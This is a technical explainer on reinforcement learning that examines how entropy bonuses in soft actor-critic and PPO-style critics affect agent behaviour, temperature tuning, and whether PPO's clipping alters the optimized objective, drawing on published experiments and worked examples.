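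These are realistic settings. The first version of SAC fixed the temperature at 1 and multiplied the rewards by a constant instead, which has the same effect on the policy as dividing the temperature by that constant. The multiplier was 5 for four of the six benchmark tasks, equivalent to τ = 0.2 in the original units of reward. (That critic's output was also in the multiplied units, five times larger than the values here.)

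In an endless task where entropy stays at 0.69 whatever the agent does, the 13.9 that entropy adds to the critic's estimate makes it too high as a forecast of return but doesn't change the policy. Every action's soft value includes the same 13.7 from later entropy, which cancels in the softmax, leaving the policy that the task rewards alone would give at that temperature.

### When episodes can end

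An episode stops producing entropy when it ends. In OpenAI's code, a factor in the critic target removes both the next value and the next entropy when a step ends the episode. With the settings above, entropy adds 1.3 to the value of a state with 10 steps left and 8.8 to the value of a state with 100 steps left. The offset is no longer constant but grows with the number of steps left, so it works like a reward for staying in the episode.

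When entropy is part of the reward, the entropy bonus can outweigh the task reward. Suppose a room has a button that gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, plus two other actions that do nothing. Pressing the button immediately maximizes return. But at τ = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, choosing evenly between the two idle actions forever has a soft value of 13.9, so the optimal soft policy presses the button with a probability of about four in a billion per step. With an entropy bonus that the critic does not count, the agent would press it with probability 0.55 at each step, because idling would have no value beyond the chance to press the button later.

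The example shows that the problem can occur with a perfect critic and ordinary settings. It does not show that SAC usually fails on tasks that end, since a smaller temperature, a larger reward or a steeper discount would change the outcome. In *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) tested variants of SAC and advised caution about including entropy in the critic's values, partly because it can obscure the task reward.

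For continuous actions, the entropy term can reduce the reward. Entropy is then computed from probability density, which can be greater than 1, so $-\ln\pi$ can be negative. A uniform choice between −1 and 1 has entropy ln 2, or 0.69, but a uniform choice over a range of width 0.1 has entropy ln 0.1, or −2.3. Ball and Roberts give about −0.88 for a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1. The policy is still random when its entropy is negative, but its choices are concentrated in a small range, measured in the units of the action.

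The choice of units therefore matters too. Measuring a joint's angle in degrees instead of radians adds ln 57.3, or about 4, to the entropy without changing the robot's behavior. This is another harmless constant in an endless task, but if falling over ends the episode, it changes how much the robot gains or loses by staying upright.

### Tuning the temperature

The right temperature depends on the size of the rewards, which differs between tasks and changes as the policy improves. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, made the adjustment automatic by restating the problem: maximize task return, subject to the policy's expected entropy at each step being at least a target $\bar H$. The temperature becomes the price of falling short of the target. SAC adjusts it by gradient descent on

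$$J(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\tau\ln\pi(a \mid s) - \tau\bar H\big],$$

whose derivative is the average entropy minus the target. The temperature falls when the policy is more random than required and rises when it is less random. The entropy can still vary between states, since only its average has to meet the target. In the exact derivation, each time step has its own temperature, found by working backward from the last step. The practical algorithm keeps a single temperature and takes one small step at a time, without the guarantees of the exact method.

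The default entropy target is minus the number of action dimensions. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six action dimensions, the target is −6. A target of −1 per dimension is the entropy of a uniform choice over a range of width 0.37, where the full range has width 2. If the policy meets the target and the temperature is 0.2, entropy contributes −1.2 per step, which adds up to −120 in an endless task with a discount factor of 0.99. The critic's estimate could then be a large negative number even when the robot's return is positive.

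The constrained problem has no such offset. Its full expression gives a reward of $r + \tau(H - \bar H)$ at each step, so entropy adds nothing to the reward of a policy that exactly meets the target. SAC's critic leaves out the $-\tau\bar H$ term, whose total is constant when all episodes have the same length but not when the agent's behavior determines how long they last.

Automatic tuning also moves the critic's target during training, because τ appears in the formula for $y$. If τ falls from 0.2 to 0.1 while the rewards stay the same and the agent keeps choosing evenly between its two actions, the entropy part of every state's value falls from 13.9 to 6.9. The critic's estimate changes slowly, because SAC's default settings move the copies used in the target only 0.5 percent of the way toward the current critics at each gradient step, and each backup at γ = 0.99 closes only one percent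 of the remaining gap. Even if the critics fitted every target perfectly, the estimate would take about 14,000 gradient steps to make half of the change. A falling critic estimate is therefore weak evidence that the policy has become worse at the task.

### Does SAC optimize the objective it states?

Ma (2022), in *Entropy Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, argues that it does not. Ma applies the soft Bellman backup repeatedly to obtain

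$$Q_{\text{soft}}(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r_t + \sum_{k \ge 1}\gamma^k\big(r_{t+k} + \tau H_{t+k}\big)\Big].$$

The entropy of step $t$ is missing here, while $J_{\text{soft}}$ includes the entropy of every step. Ma concludes that SAC actually optimizes

$$\eta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_t + \gamma\tau H_{t+1}\big),$$

which credits each action with the entropy of the state that follows. The average of $Q_{\text{soft}}$ over the policy's actions is indeed the value function for this objective.

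Relabeling the steps in the sum shows how little separates the two objectives:

$$J_{\text{soft}}(\pi) - \eta(\pi) = \tau\,\mathbb{E}[H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_0))].$$

They differ only in the entropy at the start of the episode, so the dispute is over whether SAC rewards randomness there. It does, because the actor's loss contains $\tau\ln\pi(a \mid s)$ for every state in the buffer, including those that start an episode.

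The junction is a clean test because the robot has only one real choice. There η contains no entropy, and the policy that maximizes it always turns right. SAC's actor loss at τ = 0.36 is lowest when the robot turns right nine times in ten, which is also the policy that maximizes $J_{\text{soft}}$. Ma's observation about $Q_{\text{soft}}$ is correct, but the conclusion about SAC's objective does not follow from it, because the proof covers only the critic and omits the entropy that the actor's loss adds back.

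Ma also argues that the soft backup is incompatible with generalized advantage estimation. This is true of the rearrangement Ma considers, but the estimator works with the PPO modification described earlier, which adds $\tau H_t$ to each reward. Ma's alternative, which puts the next state's entropy into the reward, is also valid. Haarnoja and colleagues had already used nearly the same rearrangement, without the factor of γ on the entropy, to prove that the soft backup converges.

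In Ma's experiments, a variant of SAC built on this alternative learned faster and more stably than the first version of SAC on several simulated robotics tasks. Ma suggests that a more consistent objective explains the improvement. But the variant also averages several sampled log-probabilities to estimate each entropy, where SAC uses one, and less noisy targets could help on their own. Ma also bounds the effect of entropy. If the absolute value of entropy never exceeds $C$, the best value under η differs from the best task return by at most $\gamma\tau C/(1-\gamma)$, which is 13.7 with the settings used above.

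SAC does depart from its written objective in the states it uses to train the actor. The policy gradient theorem weights states by how often the current policy visits them, but the buffer contains states that older policies visited. Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2021), in *Global Optimality and Finite Sample Analysis of Softmax Off-Policy Actor Critic*, studied actor updates that leave this mismatch uncorrected. Such an update is not a gradient of the objective, but they proved that a tabular version still reaches the best policy and extended their analysis to soft actor-critic methods. When every state has its own parameters, the best choice in a state does not depend on how often training samples it, but a neural network shares parameters between states, so the contents of the buffer can influence which states the policy handles well.

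### Keeping return and entropy apart

One number can't show how much of a soft value comes from the task, but two critics can. One learns the return and the other learns the future entropy, without the temperature:

$$Q_r(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma Q_r(s',a'), \qquad Q_H(s,a) \leftarrow \gamma\big(-\ln\pi(a' \mid s') + Q_H(s',a')\big).$$

The actor uses $Q_r + \tau Q_H$, which equals $Q_{\text{soft}}$ when both critics are accurate. Averaging each critic over the policy's actions, and adding the current step's entropy to the second, gives the two parts of a state's value:

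| State | Task return | τ × discounted entropy | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, τ = 0.36 | 1.72 | 0.12 | 1.84 |
| Start of the two-path example, τ = 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 1.14 |
| Room with the button, τ = 0.2 | 0.00 | 13.86 | 13.86 |

In the room with the button, a single critic's value estimate would be higher than the reward for finishing the task, while the separate return critic's estimate would be close to zero because the agent earns almost no reward.

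*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) introduces a more general version called SAC-D. Its critic has one output for each part of the reward, such as fuel use and a safe landing for a simulated spacecraft, and one more for entropy. The entropy output includes the temperature τ, so its target changes when the temperature does. The formulas above keep τ outside the two predictions, so they change only when the policy does, and a new temperature can be applied to them immediately.

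Splitting the critic complicates the rule of using the smaller of two estimates. Taking the smaller value separately for each part could combine one network's return with the other's entropy, giving a sum lower than either network's own total. SAC-D instead takes every part from the network with the lower total.

The size of the entropy part is a poor guide to its effect on behavior. MacGlashan and colleagues measure a component's influence by how much the actor's gradient would change without it, and illustrate that a large component has little influence if it is nearly the same for every action. In the endless task with constant entropy, the entropy critic adds 13.7 to the estimated value of every action, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices. In the room with the button, it adds 13.7 for idling and 0 for pressing, and that difference outweighs the reward of 10.

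## Does it help to let the critic count entropy?

In most published comparisons, removing entropy from the critic's targets either made no difference to performance or improved it. The clearest gains from keeping it come from a version of PPO whose critic counts entropy only a few steps ahead. Most of these experiments keep an entropy term in the actor's training signal, so they test only whether the critic should predict entropy too and can't show whether randomness helps at all.

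### Early results on Atari

In 2017, Schulman and colleagues compared their naive and proper gradient estimators on Atari games. They started from a well-tuned A2C, a synchronous version of A3C, and added entropy to the returns. Both versions used a temperature of 0.01 and trained for 320 million frames, with three random seeds. The proper version performed as well as the naive one, or possibly slightly better. The other settings had been tuned for the naive version, so the test may understate how well the proper one can perform.

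However, the proper version added plain entropy to the return, which also rewarded the agent for surviving longer. With 18 joystick actions, the entropy term added at most 0.029 per step.

A second experiment in the same paper suggests that such bonuses matter. Schulman and colleagues modified DQN (deep Q-network), which learns action values and has no separate actor. One version added entropy to the critic target, and another subtracted a penalty for KL divergence from a uniform policy. The two versions differ only by a constant at each step. With τ = 0.1, the entropy version seemed slightly better than ordinary DQN, while the KL version was worse. They concluded, from only two runs per game, that the benefit may have come from the constant, which encourages longer episodes.

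### A chain that SAC fails to finish

In 2022, Yu and colleagues compared SAC with two variants on a much wider range of tasks. SACLite removes entropy from the critic's targets and keeps it in the actor's loss, as A3C does. SACZero keeps entropy in both places but subtracts its running average from the entropy reward. If the policy's entropy is at its target, this subtraction has the same effect as the $-\tau\bar H$ term that SAC's critic omits.

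Their simplest task, SimpleChain, has five positions in a row. The agent starts at the left end and picks a number between −1 and 1 at each step. A number of at least 0.8 moves it right, and any other number moves it left. Each step gives a reward of −0.05 until the agent reaches the right end, where the episode finishes.

A uniformly random policy moves right one time in ten and needs about 9,200 steps on average to reach the end. Its entropy is ln 2, so at τ = 0.2 it earns a bonus of 0.14 per step, more than the step penalty of 0.05. With γ = 0.99, wandering forever has a soft value of about 8.9. Going straight to the end loses up to 0.2 in task reward. It also requires picking numbers from a range of width 0.2, where the entropy is −1.6, which subtracts another 0.32 per step. A critic that leaves out entropy gives wandering forever a value of −5, so finishing is clearly better.

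The training runs matched this analysis. With the temperature fixed at 0.2, SAC made almost no progress and its value estimates kept rising, while SACLite and SACZero both learned the task. With automatic tuning, SAC eventually succeeded every time but needed more data, and its value estimates far overestimated the return until the temperature fell. For a uniform policy, the entropy bonus is smaller than the step penalty only when the temperature is below 0.072. When Yu and colleagues changed the task so that reaching the right end no longer finished the episode, all three methods learned to spend 47 of the 50 steps there, the maximum possible.

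The same problem appeared on a simulated two-legged robot that earns up to 300 for walking to a distant goal and loses 100 if it falls. All three methods started with a temperature of 1. At that temperature, a robot that chooses torques uniformly at random for its four joints earns an entropy reward of 2.8 per step, which adds up to 300 after 108 steps. After about a million steps of training, the SAC robot was doing the splits. It stayed in place without falling, so the episode ran to its limit of 1,600 steps and the entropy reward accumulated. Automatic tuning had nearly eliminated that reward by 1.2 million steps, but the robot was still doing the splits at 2 million. SACLite and SACZero abandoned the behavior quickly.

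Across the full set of tasks, SACLite did at least about as well as SAC:

| Tasks | SAC compared with SACLite |
|---|---|
| Four robot-arm tasks | Much worse on two |
| Four tasks with walkers, a lander and a race car | SACLite did well throughout; SAC struggled on the standard walking task |
| Four standard locomotion tasks | Very close |
| Eight DeepMind control tasks | Much worse on three, nearly equal on five |
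| Six navigation tasks with a safety constraint | Slower on four; on the other two, low success and constraint not met |

SACZero also scored close to the others on the locomotion tasks, except on HalfCheetah, where it did better. Haarnoja and colleagues included these four tasks in the benchmarks they used to introduce SAC, so the original benchmarks gave little sign of a problem.

### Separate coefficients for the actor and the critic

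Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani (2025), in *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, looked at a version of SAC for finite sets of actions, which works poorly on Atari. They gave the critic its own entropy coefficient, ζ, and kept τ for the actor. The critic's output, $Q_\zeta$, learns from SAC's usual target with ζ in place of τ. One of their actor objectives is

$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[Q_\zeta(s,a) - \tau\ln\pi(a \mid s)\big] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

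The last term keeps the new policy near the old one, and a larger step size η weakens it. Letting η grow without limit and setting ζ = τ gives discrete SAC. Setting ζ = 0 instead leaves entropy only in the actor.

Both versions trained on 20 Atari games for 10 million steps, with five seeds each. With automatic temperature tuning, setting ζ to 0 improved the results substantially. The actor-only version reached 0.92, compared with 0.78 for DQN and 0.68 for PPO. These scores average the middle half of all runs, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. The advantage over default discrete SAC also held on 20 other console games with many more actions.

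However, when Asad and colleagues tuned a fixed temperature for each game, discrete SAC performed well with or without entropy in the critic. The failure therefore comes from combining critic entropy with automatic tuning, probably because automatic tuning changes what the critic's output measures while the actor is learning from it. With ζ = 0, a change in temperature directly affects the actor's loss but not the reward in the critic's target.

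Removing entropy from the actor as well reduced the score to about zero. The policy quickly lost its randomness and stopped exploring. Some of the other actor objectives did well without entropy, provided each update took ten gradient steps instead of one, and one of them scored 1.12. The KL term in such objectives can preserve randomness by slowing the policy's changes, and discrete SAC lacks this protection.

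Asad and colleagues also proved convergence for tabular policies with unequal coefficients. Their bound on the distance from the best soft value includes a penalty of

$$\frac{2\,|\tau - \zeta|\ln n}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

for $n$ actions. With τ = 0.01, ζ = 0, 18 actions and γ = 0.99, the penalty is about 58,000. Their proof assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so no soft value can exceed 103 at these settings. The bound therefore says nothing useful about performance at this discount, and the case for ζ = 0 rests on the experiments.

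### Counting only the next few steps

Choe and Kim (2025), in *Maximum Entropy Softmax Policy Gradient via Entropy Advantage Estimation*, report better results from counting future entropy. Their method, EAPO (entropy advantage policy optimization), adds a second critic output $V_H$ to PPO that predicts only entropy and has its own discount factor, $\gamma_H$. The one-step surprise in entropy is

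$$\delta^H_t = -\ln\pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \gamma_H V_H(s_{t+1}) - V_H(s_t).$$

EAPO uses generalized advantage estimation to turn these surprises into an entropy advantage, then adds τ times that entropy advantage to the ordinary advantage. The combined advantage replaces PPO's separate entropy bonus.

The discount factor $\gamma_H$ lets EAPO move between the two ways of using entropy. If it is 0, an accurate $V_H$ equals the current state's entropy, and the entropy advantage is $-\ln\pi(a_t \mid s_t) - H_t$. Before clipping takes effect, this advantage contributes $\tau\nabla H_t$ to the gradient on average, the same as the ordinary bonus. If $\gamma_H$ equals the discount for task reward, EAPO uses the full entropy reward. In between, a constant entropy adds up to $1/(1-\gamma_H)$ times its per-step value, so lowering $\gamma_H$ from 0.99 to 0.8 reduces the total from 100 steps' worth to 5.

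Choe and Kim illustrate the effect with a small grid where the shortest route to the goal takes 10 steps. The average episode lengths after training were:

| Method | τ = 0.002 | τ = 0.003 | τ = 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy added to the task reward | 10.0 | 147.6 | 205.6 |
| Separate entropy critic, $\gamma_H$ = 0.99 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 252.2 |
| Separate entropy critic, $\gamma_H$ = 0.9 | 10.1 | 10.7 | 11.8 |

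A separate critic helped at the middle temperature but failed at the highest one until its horizon was shorter.

The largest test used 16 games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. Agents trained on 200 levels of each game, with ten seeds, and then played 100 unseen levels. With $\gamma_H$ = 0.8, EAPO's average normalized score on unseen levels was 0.54 ± 0.06, compared with 0.42 ± 0.07 for PPO with an entropy bonus (95 percent confidence intervals). In one game, Plunder, EAPO scored 9.0 and PPO scored 4.2.

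On four simulated robotics tasks with discretized actions, EAPO matched or beat PPO with its best entropy coefficient, and a version built on TRPO (trust region policy optimization, a predecessor of PPO) matched or beat plain TRPO. Choe and Kim call the gains relatively modest. They chose $\gamma_H$ and the other entropy settings separately for each robot and tried three coefficients for PPO, so some of the difference could come from tuning.

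EAPO also did better than PPO on a task where the agent must find a key and open a door to reach the goal. It succeeded with all ten seeds, while PPO succeeded with three. But EAPO used a temperature of 0.00001 and PPO used entropy coefficients of 0.01 and 0.001, so the two methods differed in how much weight they gave entropy as well as in where they used it.

### When good states allow little randomness

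An entropy reward can also mislead an agent when every path has the same length. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example with two branches. In the good branch, the agent picks a number between −1 and 1. It earns 1 if the number is within 0.1 of zero and loses 20 otherwise. In the bad branch, the agent loses 1 whatever number it picks.

The temperature is 1. To do well in the good branch, the policy must stay within a range of width 0.2, so its entropy is ln 0.2, or −1.61, and the soft value is about 1 − 1.61 = −0.61. The policy always loses in the bad branch, but a uniform choice there has entropy 0.69, so the soft value is −1 + 0.69 = −0.31. The bad branch therefore has the higher soft value.

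One step earlier, with γ = 0.99, these values become −0.603 and −0.304. If the first choice follows an exact softmax, the agent takes the good branch 43 percent of the time. With an entropy bonus that the critic does not count, the two branches have values of about +0.99 and −0.99, and the agent takes the good one 88 percent of the time. In the experiment, SAC took the bad branch in almost every episode, which is worse than the exact soft policy. SAC's Gaussian policy can't match the softmax, which made the effect of entropy stronger.

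Zhang and colleagues also proved that such traps can be added to any problem with continuous actions. They insert extra states that make the best soft policy arbitrarily bad at a chosen state, without changing which policy maximizes return. The proof doesn't show how often real tasks contain such states.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the effect in simulated control tasks. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a track, flying a quadrotor with realistic dynamics and walking with a four-legged robot. It did better at balancing a two-link arm, getting around a wall and hopping. SAC and PPO differ in many ways besides entropy, so they also trained a second critic without entropy on the data SAC had collected. When the vehicle was about to leave the track, this critic gave its highest values to actions that steered back, while the soft critic gave higher values to drifting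 further away.

They then changed SAC so that the actor used the second critic wherever the two critics disagreed strongly. The vehicle learned to brake and return to the track, and the quadrotor followed its path much better. This is more direct evidence than the comparison with PPO, since the rest of SAC stayed the same. Automatic temperature tuning helped on some of the hard tasks, but SAC still did not outperform PPO.

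### The case for an entropy reward

Supporters of the entropy reward expect it to draw an agent toward states where its policy is still random, which are often states it has not yet learned to handle. This can help when a temporary drop in reward leads to a better solution. In the hopping task, SAC's soft critic assigned a high value to a risky forward lean, while the ordinary critic assigned it a low value at that stage of training. The lean later led to higher rewards. Entropy can also smooth the actor's objective, making the actor less likely to get stuck in a local optimum.

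There is also a mathematical argument that entropy makes a policy robust, from Eysenbach and Levine (2021). The idea is easiest to see in one state with $n$ actions. Suppose that an adversary sees the policy and then changes the reward of each action by $d(a)$. The adversary can lower some rewards only if it raises others enough to satisfy the constraint below. The worst average reward that it can cause is then the soft value minus a constant:

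$$\min_d\ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[r(a) + d(a)] = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[r(a)] + \tau H(\pi) - \tau\ln n, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_a e^{-d(a)/\tau} \le 1.$$

The worst change is $d(a) = -\tau\ln(n\pi(a))$, which lowers the reward of actions that the policy takes more often than chance and raises the reward of the rest. At the junction with τ = 0.36, a robot that always turns right earns 1.80 normally and 1.55 in the worst case. The soft policy, which turns right nine times in ten, earns less normally (1.72) but more in the worst case (1.59).

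With many states, the adversary can make such a change in each one, and the worst total return depends on the policy's total entropy across the states it visits. The guarantee is therefore strongest for a policy that maximizes return plus total entropy. An actor with only an entropy bonus is also random, but it does not maximize this sum.

Yu and colleagues tested whether the missing guarantee matters in practice. After training SAC and SACLite to cross a room diagonally, they added an L-shaped obstacle. Over 500 episodes, SAC's average return was 9.46 and SACLite's was 9.68. SACLite also did well when they applied the adversary's reward changes at a fixed temperature of 0.1. These results show that a policy trained without an entropy reward can cope with a new obstacle. The difference in return is small and comes from a single task, so it doesn't show that SACLite is more robust than SAC.

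On Procgen, raising EAPO's temperature from 0.005 to 0.02 improved its average score on unseen levels from 0.51 to 0.54, while training scores stayed similar or fell slightly. Raising PPO's entropy coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 also improved its average score on unseen levels, from 0.38 to 0.42, so this benefit of extra entropy does not seem to depend on the critic counting it.

### Why the results differ

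The temperature explains part of the disagreement. Schulman and colleagues used a small, fixed temperature of 0.01, and the two versions of A2C performed about equally. Yu and colleagues started at 1 and let it fall. In their robot-arm tasks, a uniform policy over four action dimensions would initially add 139 to every state's soft value at γ = 0.98. They clipped the normalized task rewards to between −1 and 1, which limited the task's contribution to between −50 and 50. A constant offset would be harmless because episodes in these tasks never truly end, but this one shrank, so the critic had to keep adjusting.

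On the box-pushing arm task, SACZero matched SACLite, which suggests that the moving offset was the main problem. On two other arm tasks, SACZero still did worse than SACLite, so differences in entropy between states probably mattered too. Starting the temperature at 0.1 reduced the problem on some tasks but made SACLite worse on a walking task with obstacles, where the agent needed more exploration early on. Removing entropy from the critic allows a high starting temperature without adding the entropy bonus to the value estimates.

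The effect also depends on whether surviving longer earns more reward. In the Procgen game BigFish, longer episodes usually mean higher scores, so a bonus for staying alive can help. In Climber and Dodgeball, an agent can move around for a long time without earning much. Choe and Kim found that reducing $\gamma_H$ from 0.99 to 0.9 clearly helped in Climber and Dodgeball and did no harm in BigFish. They also tested a discrete version of SAC designed to be more stable. It got reasonable scores only in BigFish and two other games where surviving longer goes with higher scores, and its overall average was 0.11.

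This makes EAPO's success compatible with SACLite's. Procgen has 15 actions, so at τ = 0.02 a uniform policy earns an entropy bonus of 0.054 per step. Over an infinite horizon, this sums to 5.4 with a discount of 0.99 but only 0.27 with EAPO's discount of 0.8. EAPO can still favor actions that keep several options open over the next few steps, while the reward for delaying the end of an episode stays small.

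Recent work has not settled on one design. *SCQ* (2026), which penalizes high value estimates for unfamiliar actions, keeps entropy in the critic's target but uses a bounded measure of entropy to limit how much randomness can add to the value. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) tried entropy in both the actor and the critic for agents that learn from images, subtracting a target level from the critic's entropy reward. Using entropy only in the actor, with the same level of exploration in every state, generally worked well and was easier to tune, though the best choice depended on the task and details of the code.

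## Does PPO's clipping change the actor's objective or only the size of its steps?

With exact gradients, clipping changes only the policy's path during training, because it has no effect until the policy has moved away from the policy that collected the batch. But when gradients are estimated from finite batches, that path can determine which policy training ends with, since an action that loses probability early may stop appearing in the samples and the actor can then converge to a worse action.

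### Which samples lose their gradient

For one sample, PPO's policy term is the smaller of $\rho\hat A$ and $\mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\hat A$, where $\rho$ is the probability ratio. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the ratio has reached 1.3. If the advantage is positive, the smaller quantity is $1.2\hat A$, which doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, so the sample's gradient is zero. If the advantage is negative, $1.3\hat A$ is smaller, and the sample keeps its full gradient, which pushes the ratio back down.

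| Ratio | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 − ε | Gradient kept, raises the ratio | Gradient removed |
| Between 1 − ε and 1 + ε | Gradient kept | Gradient kept |
| Above 1 + ε | Gradient removed | Gradient kept, lowers the ratio |

Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, put all six cases into one formula:

$$\nabla L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\hat A\,\nabla\rho\cdot\mathbb{1}\big(|\rho-1|\le\epsilon\ \text{ or }\ (\rho-1)\hat A\le 0\big)\Big].$$

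The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. It depends on the advantage's sign but not its size.

### The first gradient step and the later ones

Clipping has no effect on the first gradient step of each batch, because every ratio is 1. If the gradient is zero at that step, the policy doesn't change, so the ratios stay at 1 and the later steps are zero too. Exact training with clipping therefore stops at the same policies as exact training without it.

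Sampling noise moves the policy even when the exact gradient is zero, and most gradient steps on each batch come after the first (15 of every 16 with the Atari defaults). In language-model training, the ratios may not start at 1, because one program generates the text and another computes the gradients. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token with identical parameters. The ratio varied most for improbable tokens, so clipping can remove some of their gradients even on the first step.

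On later steps at the junction, with ε = 0.2, right turns (advantage +0.6) stop contributing to the gradient once their probability has risen from 0.25 past 0.30. Left turns (advantage −0.2) keep contributing until their probability has fallen from 0.75 to 0.60, at which point the probability of turning right is 0.40. The actor therefore keeps making right turns more likely until their ratio is 1.6, even though the nominal limit is 1.2.

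### How noise and critic errors interact with clipping

Advantage estimates are noisy in practice. For example, an action's sampled advantage might be +11 one time in ten and −1 otherwise, for a mean of +0.2. A token that rarely leads a language model to a correct solution might have advantages like these. While the probability ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2, the surrogate's average slope with respect to the ratio is +0.2, so the action becomes more likely. Above 1.2, clipping removes the gradient from the +11 samples but not from the −1 samples, so the average slope becomes 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9. The surrogate therefore peaks at 1.2, whereas with a noiseless advantage of +0.2 it would be flat above that point.

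This can change which action gains the most probability from a batch. In a three-action example, the noisy action has a probability of 0.1, and a second action has a probability of 0.1 and a constant advantage of +0.1. The third has a probability of 0.8 and an advantage of −0.0375, so the average advantage is zero. Even with unlimited samples, the clipped surrogate is highest when the noisy action's probability is 0.12, the third's is at most 0.64 and the second's is at least 0.24. The second action gains much more probability than the noisy one, although its mean advantage is half as large.

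The preference is temporary because the state's value rises as the third action's probability approaches zero. Once the state's value exceeds the second action's value, the second action's advantage becomes negative. The noisy action's mean advantage stays positive, so its probability can keep growing by a fifth per batch.

With clipping, critic errors can also change how far the actor moves, even errors that depend only on the state and would otherwise average out. Suppose the critic estimates the junction's value at 0.9 instead of 1.2, and the advantages are complete returns minus this estimate. The advantages are then +0.9 for right and +0.1 for left, instead of +0.6 and −0.2. The difference is still 0.8, so the average gradient is unchanged until the probability of turning right reaches 0.30. Clipping then removes the gradient from right turns, and the gradient from left turns pushes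 the policy back toward left. The surrogate therefore peaks at 0.30, while with an accurate critic it rises until 0.40. Subtracting the batch mean can also flip the signs of advantages.

In *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how critic error and clipping interact on a chain of eight steps. With 64 updates per batch, the part of the actor's update that came from critic error and clipping together averaged 0.0020 for a slow-learning critic and 0.0004 for a fast one. With 16 updates, the policy never moved far enough for clipping to take effect.

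The critic's regression still uses the samples that clipping removes from the actor's gradient, and its next targets are the returns of whatever policy the actor reaches. At the junction, an accurate critic would predict 1.24 if the probability of turning right stopped at 0.30 and 1.32 if it stopped at 0.40, with no penalty for clipping in either prediction.

### The argument that clipping changes only the path

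Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022), in *Mirror Learning*, rewrote the clipped surrogate as the ordinary one minus a penalty, which they call a drift:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\rho A\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi\big],\qquad \Phi = \max\big(0,\ [\rho - \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)]\,A\big).$$

The penalty is never negative, and it is zero whenever the ratio is within the limits. The old policy scores zero on this objective, so a new policy that maximizes it in every state must score at least zero in each one. The new policy's average advantage in each state is therefore at least as large as the penalty, and so nonnegative, which guarantees that the return does not fall.

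Training can't settle on a policy that could still be improved, because a small enough change toward better actions would raise the objective while keeping every ratio within the clipping limits, where there is no penalty. Maximizing the objective would therefore move the policy. Kuba and colleagues conclude that the policy's return improves steadily and converges to the best possible value.

The argument still holds with unbiased noise if the batch is large enough to average it out, because the averaged penalty is still zero near the old policy. An error in the critic that depends only on the state is harmless for the same reason. But the theorem requires exact maximization with a free choice of policy in every state, while PPO takes a limited number of gradient steps on a neural network using a finite batch.

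The rewriting also requires the old policy to give every action some probability. The clipped surrogate is flat once a bad action has lost 20 percent of its probability, so an exact maximizer may reduce that probability to zero. Suppose the action leads to a room that the agent handles badly at first and later learns to handle well. The action would then be a good choice, but the batch would contain no samples of it to raise its probability. A softmax policy never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, but the probability can get so close to zero that the action is never sampled.

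Kuba and colleagues tested KL divergence and two other distance measures as penalties, and also ran without a penalty, but they didn't test PPO's penalty. Their experiments used three small environments with one seed each.

*PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (2023) proves that a tabular policy converges to the best values when trained by a version of PPO that updates it with mirror descent. The proof assumes that the data include every state-action pair infinitely often, so the agent never stops trying any action, and that no state appears twice in one batch.

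*Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) studies a clipped method for controllers that plan with a model. With unlimited data, the gap between the clipped and unclipped surrogates shrinks with the square of the step size, while the improvement from a step shrinks only in proportion to the step size. The smallest squared gradient found in $K$ iterations therefore falls at least as fast as $1/K$. The proof assumes that each update finds the surrogate's best value, or at least improves the surrogate by a certain amount. It guarantees that the gradient approaches zero, but this can also happen at a suboptimal policy.

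### How the path can change the outcome

Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, tested PPO on a problem with one state and 100 actions. About half of the actions earn nothing, the best action earns 1 on average, and the rest earn about 0.5. PPO with clipping settled on actions worth 0.5 in about half of its runs, while PPO with a KL penalty reliably found the best action.

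A batch often contains bad and mediocre actions but not the best one. The mediocre actions then have positive advantages, and clipping lets the probability of each rise by up to 20 percent. Some of that probability comes from the best action, which is then less likely to appear in the next batch.

With a KL penalty of weight β, the best new policy multiplies each action's old probability by a factor proportional to $e^{A/\beta}$ (for one of the two directions of KL that Hsu and colleagues tested). An action with a slightly positive advantage therefore becomes only slightly more likely. With clipping, the same action's probability can rise by the full 20 percent, given enough gradient steps, which may explain part of the difference.

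Lowering the learning rate 100-fold reduced clipping's failure rate to 15 percent, while one of the KL versions succeeded in all 20 runs. With 1,000 actions, even the KL versions found the best action only about 30 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent for clipping. Sparse sampling therefore causes some of the failures, and clipping adds to them.

The critic can't reveal this failure. Once the policy always picks an action worth 0.5, an accurate critic values the state at 0.5 and the samples' average advantage is zero, even though another action earns 1.

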